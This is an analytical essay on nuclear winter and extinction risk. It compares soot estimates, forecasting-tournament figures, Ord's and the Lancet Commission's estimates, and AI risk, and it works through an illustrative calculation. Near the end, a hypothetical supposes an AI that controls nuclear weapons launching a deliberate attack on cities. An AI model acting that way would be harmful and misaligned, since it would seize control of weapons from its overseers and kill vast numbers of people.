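The committee's main recommendation is a set of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run different models with the same inputs, so any disagreement must come from the models. Climate scientists have set up more than 30 such projects. For nuclear war, the committee wants each project to pass a lower and an upper bound to the next. Fire modellers would give climate modellers a range of soot amounts, climate modellers would give crop modellers a range of temperatures, and so on.

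Comparing models would help with disputes like the one over why soot disappeared so quickly in the Canadian model, but it cannot correct an error that all the models share or replace measurements of what is inside a city block. The committee made so many recommendations that it called the list "daunting", and it did not say which should come first.

In CISAC's summary of his October 2026 lecture, Brian Toon complains that no US federal agency has developed a research programme, "just as they have avoided doing for the past 40 years". He notes that scientists have written thousands of papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs but only tens on what a nuclear war might do to people. Toon works in the field and could benefit from such funding, but his proposals are modest, and include using satellite data on building volumes to estimate fuel and measuring the smoke from burning buildings.

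### The United Nations panel

The next large review is due in 2027 from an independent panel that the UN General Assembly voted to set up in December 2024. It will be the UN's first study of the subject since 1988. According to Ross, China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. The panel's mandate is wider than the National Academies' because it includes radiation. On its page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists seven areas of research, from atmospheric science to economics.

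The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* names the panel's 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos and Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked with Alan Robock on the 2007 simulations of 50 and 150 Tg of smoke. The panel also includes Zhao Wuwen, who works at the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons, and Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki.

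If scientists from both sides of the soot dispute can agree on a range, that range will carry more weight than anything either side has published alone. But they might agree only that more research is needed. The panel was still working in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. The panel's mandate covers physical effects and social consequences but not the probability of extinction.

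### Does the dispute follow institutional interest?

Ross, a historian at Georgetown University, thinks that where scientists work helps explain what they conclude. His account of the 1980s was too simple, but his case about the present is more detailed.

University scientists now use the term "self-assured destruction" for Sagan's idea that a first strike could be suicidal. If the idea is right, the case for weapons designed to strike first is weaker. Los Alamos and Livermore design such weapons, and Ross argues that they therefore gain from studies that find mild effects. He also criticises the laboratories for not collaborating with university researchers, who have far fewer resources and learn about the laboratories' projects from conferences and publications.

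Ross's main example is Dubey, who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that scientists had to be "even handed" because the issue affected national security, and that other countries were less guided by science than the United States. Ross replies that being impartial does not mean preferring the milder estimate. He is right, because a scientist who favors moderate numbers regardless of the evidence is also biased, even if those numbers sound more responsible.

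However, the results only partly follow the split between institutions. Livermore's 2020 fire simulations support part of the Rutgers-Colorado case, and the two sides' climate results for 5 Tg of soot are similar. The recent simulations with unusually weak cooling came from Canada, not from an American weapons laboratory.

University scientists also have interests. Carl Sagan campaigned for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and researchers who have spent decades on nuclear winter have reputations to protect. Ross accepts that neither side is politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian scientists is often legitimate.

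Researchers' affiliations are most useful for deciding what to check. The Los Alamos group was reportedly reluctant to simulate an attack on a foreign city, and this affected its result because the American suburb it used instead held little fuel. But critics identified the problem by calculating the fuel load, and anyone can repeat that calculation. When outsiders cannot check a result because the data or code is secret, it is reasonable to give more weight to who produced it.

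### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most detailed forecasts of extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on the risks in question, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next year or two.

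*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 study that uses the tournament's results, describes the procedure. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of the same type. The organisers next merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

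Deaths from a nuclear winter counted as deaths from the nuclear war that caused it. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the nuclear figures come from reader comments under it that discuss the full results.

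| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The institute reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks, with the experts' figure seven to eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups also considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

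#### What participants wrote about nuclear winter

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* explains that each team summarized its arguments and the institute's staff picked out the most common and influential ones. Those who thought extinction very unlikely argued that some people would live through even the worst case on islands or in caves. They listed New Zealand, Madagascar, the Pacific islands and the highlands of Papua New Guinea as likely refuges. One participant thought several regions could support hundreds of millions of people during a nuclear winter.

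These arguments broadly agree with the research on island refuges. A weaker argument was that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer. Its research stations depend on food and fuel from other continents, so their staff would be among the worst placed to survive for a decade. The summaries do not represent a consensus, because some participants wrote much more than others.

#### Why the numbers may be too high

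The forecasts are surprisingly high for people who expected so many survivors. Suppose that every catastrophe the superforecasters expected were a nuclear war. The chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction would then be

$$\frac{0.074\%}{9\%} \approx 0.8\%$$

The same calculation gives about 2.8% for the experts. The participants also expected catastrophes from other causes, so their implied chances of extinction after a nuclear catastrophe must be higher. The calculation is rough because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other. Luke Oman, who modelled the 150 Tg winter, put the chance that it would kill everyone at no more than 0.01%.

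Some of this gap may be justified. The forecasts run to 2100, by which time arsenals could be much larger, and forecasters have to allow for effects nobody has thought of. But people also find it hard to express very small probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants. Even a tenfold effect would matter here, and nobody had tested the participants for it at the time.

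The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war too, so the answers may partly reflect a general outlook. Ten of the 161 people who answered the nuclear question gave a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could justify.

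#### Whether accuracy can decide between them

The tournament was meant to test whether debate would bring participants' views closer together, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.074% to the experts' 0.55%, and accuracy over three years may have little to do with accuracy over eighty.

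The forecasts are also old. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than three years before the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired.

The tournament's categories overlap, which is its biggest limitation for assessing AI. If an AI started a nuclear war that killed everyone, the deaths would count as nuclear, and presumably also as caused by AI. Neither figure gives the probability of that sequence, and adding the two would count it twice.

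### Ord's estimates and more recent ones

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known individual estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that he put the total risk over the next century at one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives his estimates for engineered pandemics (about 1 in 30) and nuclear war (about 1 in 1,000). Both works call these figures probabilities of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse with survivors.

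Ord's nuclear figure of 1 in 1,000 looks very low because it is less than a fifth of the tournament experts' 0.55%, even though it covers more outcomes than extinction. Part of the reason may be his optimism that New Zealand would come through a nuclear war well enough to make recovery likely. If Boyd and Wilson are right to doubt this, his figure may be too low, even if the chance of extinction itself is below 1 in 1,000.

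Ord puts the risk from AI at about 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the tournament's participants put the ratio at about five for extinction. The ratios differ mostly because the estimates of AI risk differ, so more research on soot would do little to close the gap.

In March 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of this, which leaves at most 2 for nuclear war and everything else.

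Individual AI researchers differ far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it close to zero. In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about AI safety may make experts more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study it.

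### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* presented a list of 17 threats to human health this century. Its 37 members came from health, economics, security and technology, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). They measured most threats in years of healthy life lost. Obesity ranked worst on that scale, and better policy could save about 23 billion of those years.

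The commission put two threats in a category of their own because of their "extinction potential". These were malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to strike this century.

Anderson (2026) explains in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission took its odds from the 2022 tournament. Its figures for AI, 0.4% and 3%, are the ones in the table above, so they should not count as a second, independent estimate. They also fit the commission's category poorly, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in general, whereas "malicious AI" suggests people using it to do harm.

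Natalia Kanem, one of the commission's chairs, described the risk of extinction from the two threats as "non-zero". This claim is as weak as the biologists' 1983 statement that extinction could not be excluded. It is enough to justify research, but a government cannot use it to compare nuclear famine with obesity.

Anderson contrasts the commission's figures with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. That is over three times the chance the tournament's experts gave for the whole period to 2100. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but Hubinger had seen four more years of AI progress than the experts had when they made their forecasts.

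### Ranking AI against nuclear war

These comparisons influence what people ask governments to do. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement uses the word "extinction" only for AI, though people sometimes read it as claiming that nuclear war could also cause extinction. It compares how much attention the dangers deserve, not how likely they are to kill everyone. A signatory could agree with RAND that nuclear weapons probably cannot end humanity. The statement also treats AI and nuclear war as separate dangers, although one could cause the other.

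Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI might kill everyone, had gone much further in *Time* magazine that March. He wanted a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. He argued that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of such an exchange to enforce the ban, though he did not propose that anyone start one.

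This ranking assumes that humanity would survive one. Suppose that enforcing the ban lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by *a* and raises the probability of nuclear war by *w*, and that such a war has a probability *q* of being an existential catastrophe itself. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future, the policy is worthwhile if

$$a > w \times q$$

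Cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point would justify almost any increase in the risk of war if *q* is 1%, as in the earlier example of a severe winter with a small chance of no recovery. It would justify an increase of only about 4 points if *q* is 24%, the higher of David Denkenberger's two estimates of lost long-term value.

The soot dispute matters more to someone who counts only the people alive today. This argument assumes that AI would kill 8 billion people and a war with 150 Tg of soot about 5 billion, so cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point would justify adding at most 1.6 points of war risk. If the same war produced hardly any soot and killed only the 360 million people who die directly in Xia's scenario, the limit would be about 22 points.

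The policy is open to several objections even if humanity would survive the war. If the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate is right, the policy could reduce AI extinction risk by at most 0.4 percentage points. Bombing might delay AI development without stopping it, or drive it into secret military projects. People in neutral countries would starve because of a policy they never agreed to, although Yudkowsky could answer that they would also die if AI killed everyone. He could also argue that a credible threat would make the bombing unnecessary, but this requires rival governments to believe that the ban protects them too.

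A nuclear war could also make other catastrophes more likely. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war could wreck international cooperation, replace democratic governments with worse ones, or lead countries to release biological weapons while their defences against disease were weak. The survivors might then build advanced AI with even less care than before, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

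## A worked calculation from soot to extinction risk

A few researchers have carried the calculation from the chance of a nuclear war to its effect on humanity's survival or long-term future. Their results differ by factors of millions. Some of the gap comes from uncertainty about soot, but most comes from the last step, where the researchers measure different outcomes and rely on very different evidence.

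### Why the published answers differ

The lowest estimate comes from Vasco Grilo, a contractor for ALLFED who was giving his own view. In 2024 he put the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 in a trillion per year. He began by multiplying three numbers:

$$0.0131 \times 0.0422 \times 10^{-6} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

The first is the yearly chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, which Grilo took from forecasts on Metaculus. The second is the chance that the war would leave the world short of food even if people shared it equally, ate all the edible animal feed and wasted nothing at home. The third is the chance that this shortage would kill everyone. He then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this result and a far lower one, 6.36 in 100 trillion, which he extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars.

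Two of these choices lower the answer a great deal. The one in a million comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That is the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, so it is a poor estimate for a year in which much of the world is starving. Luke Oman's figure for a 150 Tg winter, 1 in 10,000, would make the product a hundred times larger. That would be somewhat too high, since Grilo's food shortage begins at about 84 Tg.

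The geometric mean is also hard to justify. Someone who thinks two estimates are equally likely to be right should use their ordinary average, which here is about 2.8 in 10 billion, or 47 times Grilo's result. The ordinary average is always at least half the larger estimate, but the geometric mean approaches zero as the smaller estimate does.

#### War and soot

Differing estimates of the chance of war explain almost none of the disagreement. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023) combines several published estimates to get about 1% a year for any nuclear war, close to Grilo's 1.31%. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses averages of 0.5% and 0.6% a year for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

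Grilo started from two estimates of the soot produced per kiloton of explosive power, one for each side of the dispute, which differ by a factor of 68. He fitted a lognormal distribution to them, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value. Its long upper tail pulled the average above the higher of the two estimates. So optimism about soot does not explain his low estimate of extinction risk.

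*A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* takes its inputs from the same two research groups but excludes extreme amounts of soot. For a war with 100 small bombs, it uses a 90% range of 0.0044 to 5 Tg of soot and replaces any value outside that range with the nearest end value. It also assumes that on average only 30% of the weapons in a large war would hit cities, and that each of the others would produce a tenth as much soot. In the results, 20% of wars with at least 100 explosions cool the land by 1 °C or more, and 1% cool it by 4 °C or more.

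The author got the lower end by reducing the 0.2 Tg from the Los Alamos simulation, on the grounds that only part of the soot would reach the stratosphere. This counts the same loss twice, because the 0.2 Tg included only soot above 12 kilometres. The lower end is still reasonable for a suburb, because the simulation turned all the burned carbon into soot, and a more realistic 2% would leave about 0.004 Tg.

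Whether the capped curve is reasonable for a city centre depends on firestorms. Mike Hinge, one of the researchers behind ALLFED's famine model, objected in a comment on *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter* that the curve treats firestorms as unlikely. The author agreed that this was the crux and had considered treating it as a yes-or-no question, but found no fair way to weigh the evidence. The capped curve averages about 0.7 Tg, whereas equal odds of 0.0044 Tg and 5 Tg would average 2.5 Tg. When the author raised the lower end to 0.5 Tg, the cooling became much more severe.

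The author also suspects other researchers of compounding small exaggerations. Multiplying four inputs that are each 50% too high makes the result about five times too high. The author admits that their own estimate may compound small errors in the opposite direction.

#### What counts as the harm

The model from Denkenberger's team has no soot term. The researchers asked 32 specialists in global catastrophes how much of humanity's long-term potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. Their average answer was 42%, well above the 24% quoted elsewhere for this work. A second version of the model, with inputs chosen by Anders Sandberg, gives an average loss of 7%.

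Multiplying a 0.6% yearly chance of war by a 42% loss of humanity's potential if war occurs gives an expected loss of about 0.25% a year. That is about 400 million times Grilo's figure, but Grilo counted only extinction, while lost potential also includes a world that recovers with worse governments or values.

| Calculation | Treatment of soot | Harm measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | lognormal, no upper limit | extinction | 5.93 in a trillion per year |
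| *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter* | capped at both ends | deaths from famine | 75,000 a year on average |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | none | lost long-term potential | 42% or 7% per full-scale war |

The difference matters for anyone choosing between nuclear risk and AI. Denkenberger and colleagues found that the next dollar spent on resilient foods would do 100 to 400 times as much for the long-term future as the next dollar spent on AI safety. Grilo, by contrast, puts the extinction risk from AI at 1 in 100,000 per year, 1.7 million times his nuclear figure, and advises donors who care about extinction to concentrate on AI. His AI estimate also starts from the lifespan of mammal species, and he then raises the resulting risk tenfold by judgement.

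Denkenberger's team reports 98 to 99% confidence in its result for the next dollar, and 84 to 93% for the hundred-millionth. These percentages describe how often resilient foods win within the model as its inputs vary, not the probability that the conclusion is true. The researchers say that uncertainty from outside the model is larger. Hanea, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, complained that the paper does not discuss the structure of its models or how the team decided that structure was robust.

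In his guide for philanthropists, Ruhl argues that nobody really knows how likely nuclear war is, what it would do or how to prevent it, and that complex formal models of these questions deserve suspicion when they lack an empirical basis. He still thinks donors can set priorities, because large wars do disproportionately more damage than small ones. He also warns them against looking only at extinction, since a collapse without recovery could be just as permanent.

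This is a good argument for keeping models simple, but not for doing without them. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, people who manage risks must often rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice. A short calculation can at least show which of those judgements matter.

### An example with illustrative inputs

The example applies the general formula from the first section, with *s* now standing for a range of soot injections:

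$$P(\text{outcome}) = P(\text{AI causes a large war}) \times \sum_s P(s \mid \text{war}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid s)$$

None of the values in the table is a forecast.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes a large nuclear war this century | 5% |
| Soot injected by that war | lognormal, median 20 Tg, 90% range 2–200 Tg |
| Chance of extinction with 150 Tg or more | 1 in 10,000 |
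| Chance of collapse with 150 Tg or more | 50% |
| Chance of either with less than 150 Tg | zero |

A lognormal curve suits soot because the emission equation multiplies several uncertain factors. The range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, which corresponds to a spread of

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} \approx 1.40$$

on the logarithmic scale. The average is then

$$20 \times e^{1.40^2/2} \approx 53 \text{ Tg}$$

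and the chance of 150 Tg or more is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(150/20)}{1.40}\right) \approx 7.5\%$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

The average is far above the median because a few wars that produce very large amounts of soot pull it up. All the extinction risk comes from those same wars, so replacing the curve with a single best guess, whether the median of 20 Tg or the average of 53 Tg, would give an extinction risk of zero.

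These inputs are weighted towards severe outcomes. By the Rutgers-Colorado group's own values, burning all the fuel in the United States and Russia would inject less than 90 Tg, so a 7.5% chance of 150 Tg or more makes sense only if the war might spread to many other countries, or if cities hold much more fuel than those values imply.

#### Extinction

Multiplying the three inputs gives

$$0.05 \times 0.075 \times 0.0001 \approx 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

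or about 4 in 10 million. If every large war were certain to inject 150 Tg, the middle term would be 1 and the risk would rise to 5 in a million. That is 13 times as much, but the increase is still less than 5 in a million. The superforecasters' 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war is 740 in a million, so settling the soot dispute in favour of the most severe estimate would add less than a hundredth of that.

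#### Collapse

The same war and the same soot produce a very different picture if the outcome is collapse:

$$0.05 \times 0.075 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0019$$

or about 0.19%. Certainty of 150 Tg would raise this to 2.5%. The ratio is 13 again, but now the increase is more than two percentage points, about the size of many estimates of the whole extinction risk from AI.

The next table adds a third view, closer to the Los Alamos group's, with a median of 2 Tg and the same spread.

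| View of the soot | Chance of 150 Tg or more | Extinction | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2 Tg | 0.1% | 5 in a billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| Median 20 Tg | 7.5% | 4 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 150 Tg for certain | 100% | 5 in a million | 1 in 40 |

A government might reasonably ignore a 1 in 40,000 chance that AI leads to collapse through nuclear winter, but not a 1 in 40 chance.

The sharp threshold at 150 Tg is unrealistic, especially for collapse, because much milder winters could starve billions of people if trade stopped. If the chance of collapse is instead 5% between 16 and 47 Tg, 20% between 47 and 150 Tg, and 50% above that, the total risk of collapse rises from 0.19% to 0.46%. More than half of that, about 0.27 percentage points, comes from winters below 150 Tg, so it would remain even if a sceptic ruled out anything larger.

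Applying the earlier example's illustrative 1% chance of no recovery to the original 0.19% gives a 19 in a million risk of permanent collapse. That is about 50 times the extinction risk in the same example, so soot matters even to someone who cares only about permanent outcomes.

### If the survival estimate is wrong

The 1 in 10,000 figure is one climate scientist's judgement. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the chance of an error matters so much when the estimated probability is very small. An expert who calculates a risk has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Allowing for a flaw in the argument, the risk becomes

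$$(1 - f) \times r + f \times g$$

where *r* is the risk the expert calculated, *f* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *g* the risk if it is. In their example, a report finds a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the true risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

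Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the research on survival is badly wrong, and that the chance of extinction with 150 Tg or more would then be 10%. The corrected chance is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.10 \approx 0.0011$$

which is 11 times the original. The total extinction risk rises from 0.4 to about 4 in a million, and the possibility of error supplies 91% of it. Refining the original 1 in 10,000 would hardly change the answer. Even if its true value were zero, the total would fall by less than a tenth.

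The error might also have nothing to do with soot. If a large nuclear war has some overlooked effect that gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone, however much soot it produces, the total becomes about 50 in a million. Knowing for certain that the war would produce 150 Tg of soot would raise that only to 55, so the soot dispute would have little effect on the extinction estimate.

#### Is a 1% chance of error too high?

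As evidence of how often research goes wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1% of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flaws never lead to one. They also report that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

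They divide possible flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. Work on nuclear war has produced all three. Scientists overlooked nuclear winter for decades, the Los Alamos group used an American suburb to represent South Asian cities, and Jeffrey Ladish miscalculated the world's urban area. Together these mistakes make a 1% chance of a serious flaw look like a modest estimate, though none of them shows that the survival research is wrong.

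The 10% is much harder to defend. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that give a surprising claim a substantial probability without much new evidence, and this objection applies here. If the survival research is wrong, the chance of extinction might be only 1 in 1,000, and the error term would then add just a tenth to the original estimate. With a 1% chance that the research is wrong, the error term about equals the original estimate when the chance of extinction in that case is 1%. Anyone who says that model error dominates the risk therefore has to argue that this chance is well above 1%.

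More arguments for survival strengthen the case only if they could fail separately. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being flawed have only a 1% chance of both being flawed. The case for survival draws on Toba, on food production in Australia and New Zealand, and on the number of scattered groups. The argument about food and, to a lesser extent, the one about scattered groups depend on the Southern Hemisphere staying fairly mild, so both weaken if the climate models are wrong about that.

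#### Why errors push tiny estimates up

Grilo accepts that a model with such a low result deserves scepticism, but warns against assuming that every tiny probability must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He also argues that truly unknown effects give no reason to move an estimate in either direction. He and Ord's team differ most clearly on this point. If the true risk were a thousand times smaller than 6 in a trillion, correcting the estimate would lower it by less than 6 in a trillion, whereas correcting an error in the other direction could raise it by far more. If Grilo's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the yearly risk would then be one in a million, his estimate rises about 170-fold.

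The same adjustment barely affects the collapse estimate. If there is a 1% chance that the 50% figure is completely wrong, the corrected value still lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. The chance of a flawed argument can therefore account for most of the extinction estimate, but the collapse estimate depends much more on ordinary uncertainty about soot and on the choice of 50%.

### When the steps depend on one another

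The example uses one soot curve and one set of survival estimates for every war, but the wars that produce the most soot may also be the hardest to survive. Suppose that one in 50 wars is a deliberate attack by an AI that controls the weapons, and that the median soot from such an attack is 60 Tg instead of 20. Suppose also that the attack burns cities in the Southern Hemisphere, so that a winter with 150 Tg or more has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone.

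The total extinction risk is then 2.9 in a million instead of 0.4, with no allowance for flawed arguments, and the rare deliberate attacks account for almost nine-tenths of it. Averaging each input over all the wars and then multiplying the averages would give only 1.2 in a million, because that method ignores the fact that the worst values occur together.

Errors within the soot estimate can also be correlated, as the amount of smoke and its height were in the Livermore simulations. Suppose the spread in the example comes from four independent, equally uncertain factors. If their errors were perfectly correlated instead, the spread would double on the logarithmic scale. The 90% range would widen from 2–200 Tg to 0.2–2,000 Tg, and the chance of 150 Tg or more would triple to 24%.

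But 2,000 Tg is impossible on the values used so far. At 11 tonnes of fuel per person, producing that much soot would mean burning the belongings and buildings of about 11 billion people, more than are alive. A soot curve this wide needs an upper limit set by the amount of fuel available, or the calculation will include extinction risk from burning more fuel than exists.

In a comment under *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Carl Shulman says an all-out war, including one against a rogue AI, makes it more likely that several weapons of mass destruction are used together. The 1 in 10,000 figure would be far too low if a pathogen were released on the islands that the cold spares, because the figure assumes survivors face only the effects of a nuclear war.

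The risks from AI and from nuclear war also affect each other. Denkenberger and colleagues model them as if they belonged to separate worlds, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A nuclear war that ended industrial civilisation could stop anyone from building advanced AI, in which case adding the two risks would overstate the total. If the survivors rebuilt and then developed AI with less care, adding the risks would understate the total.
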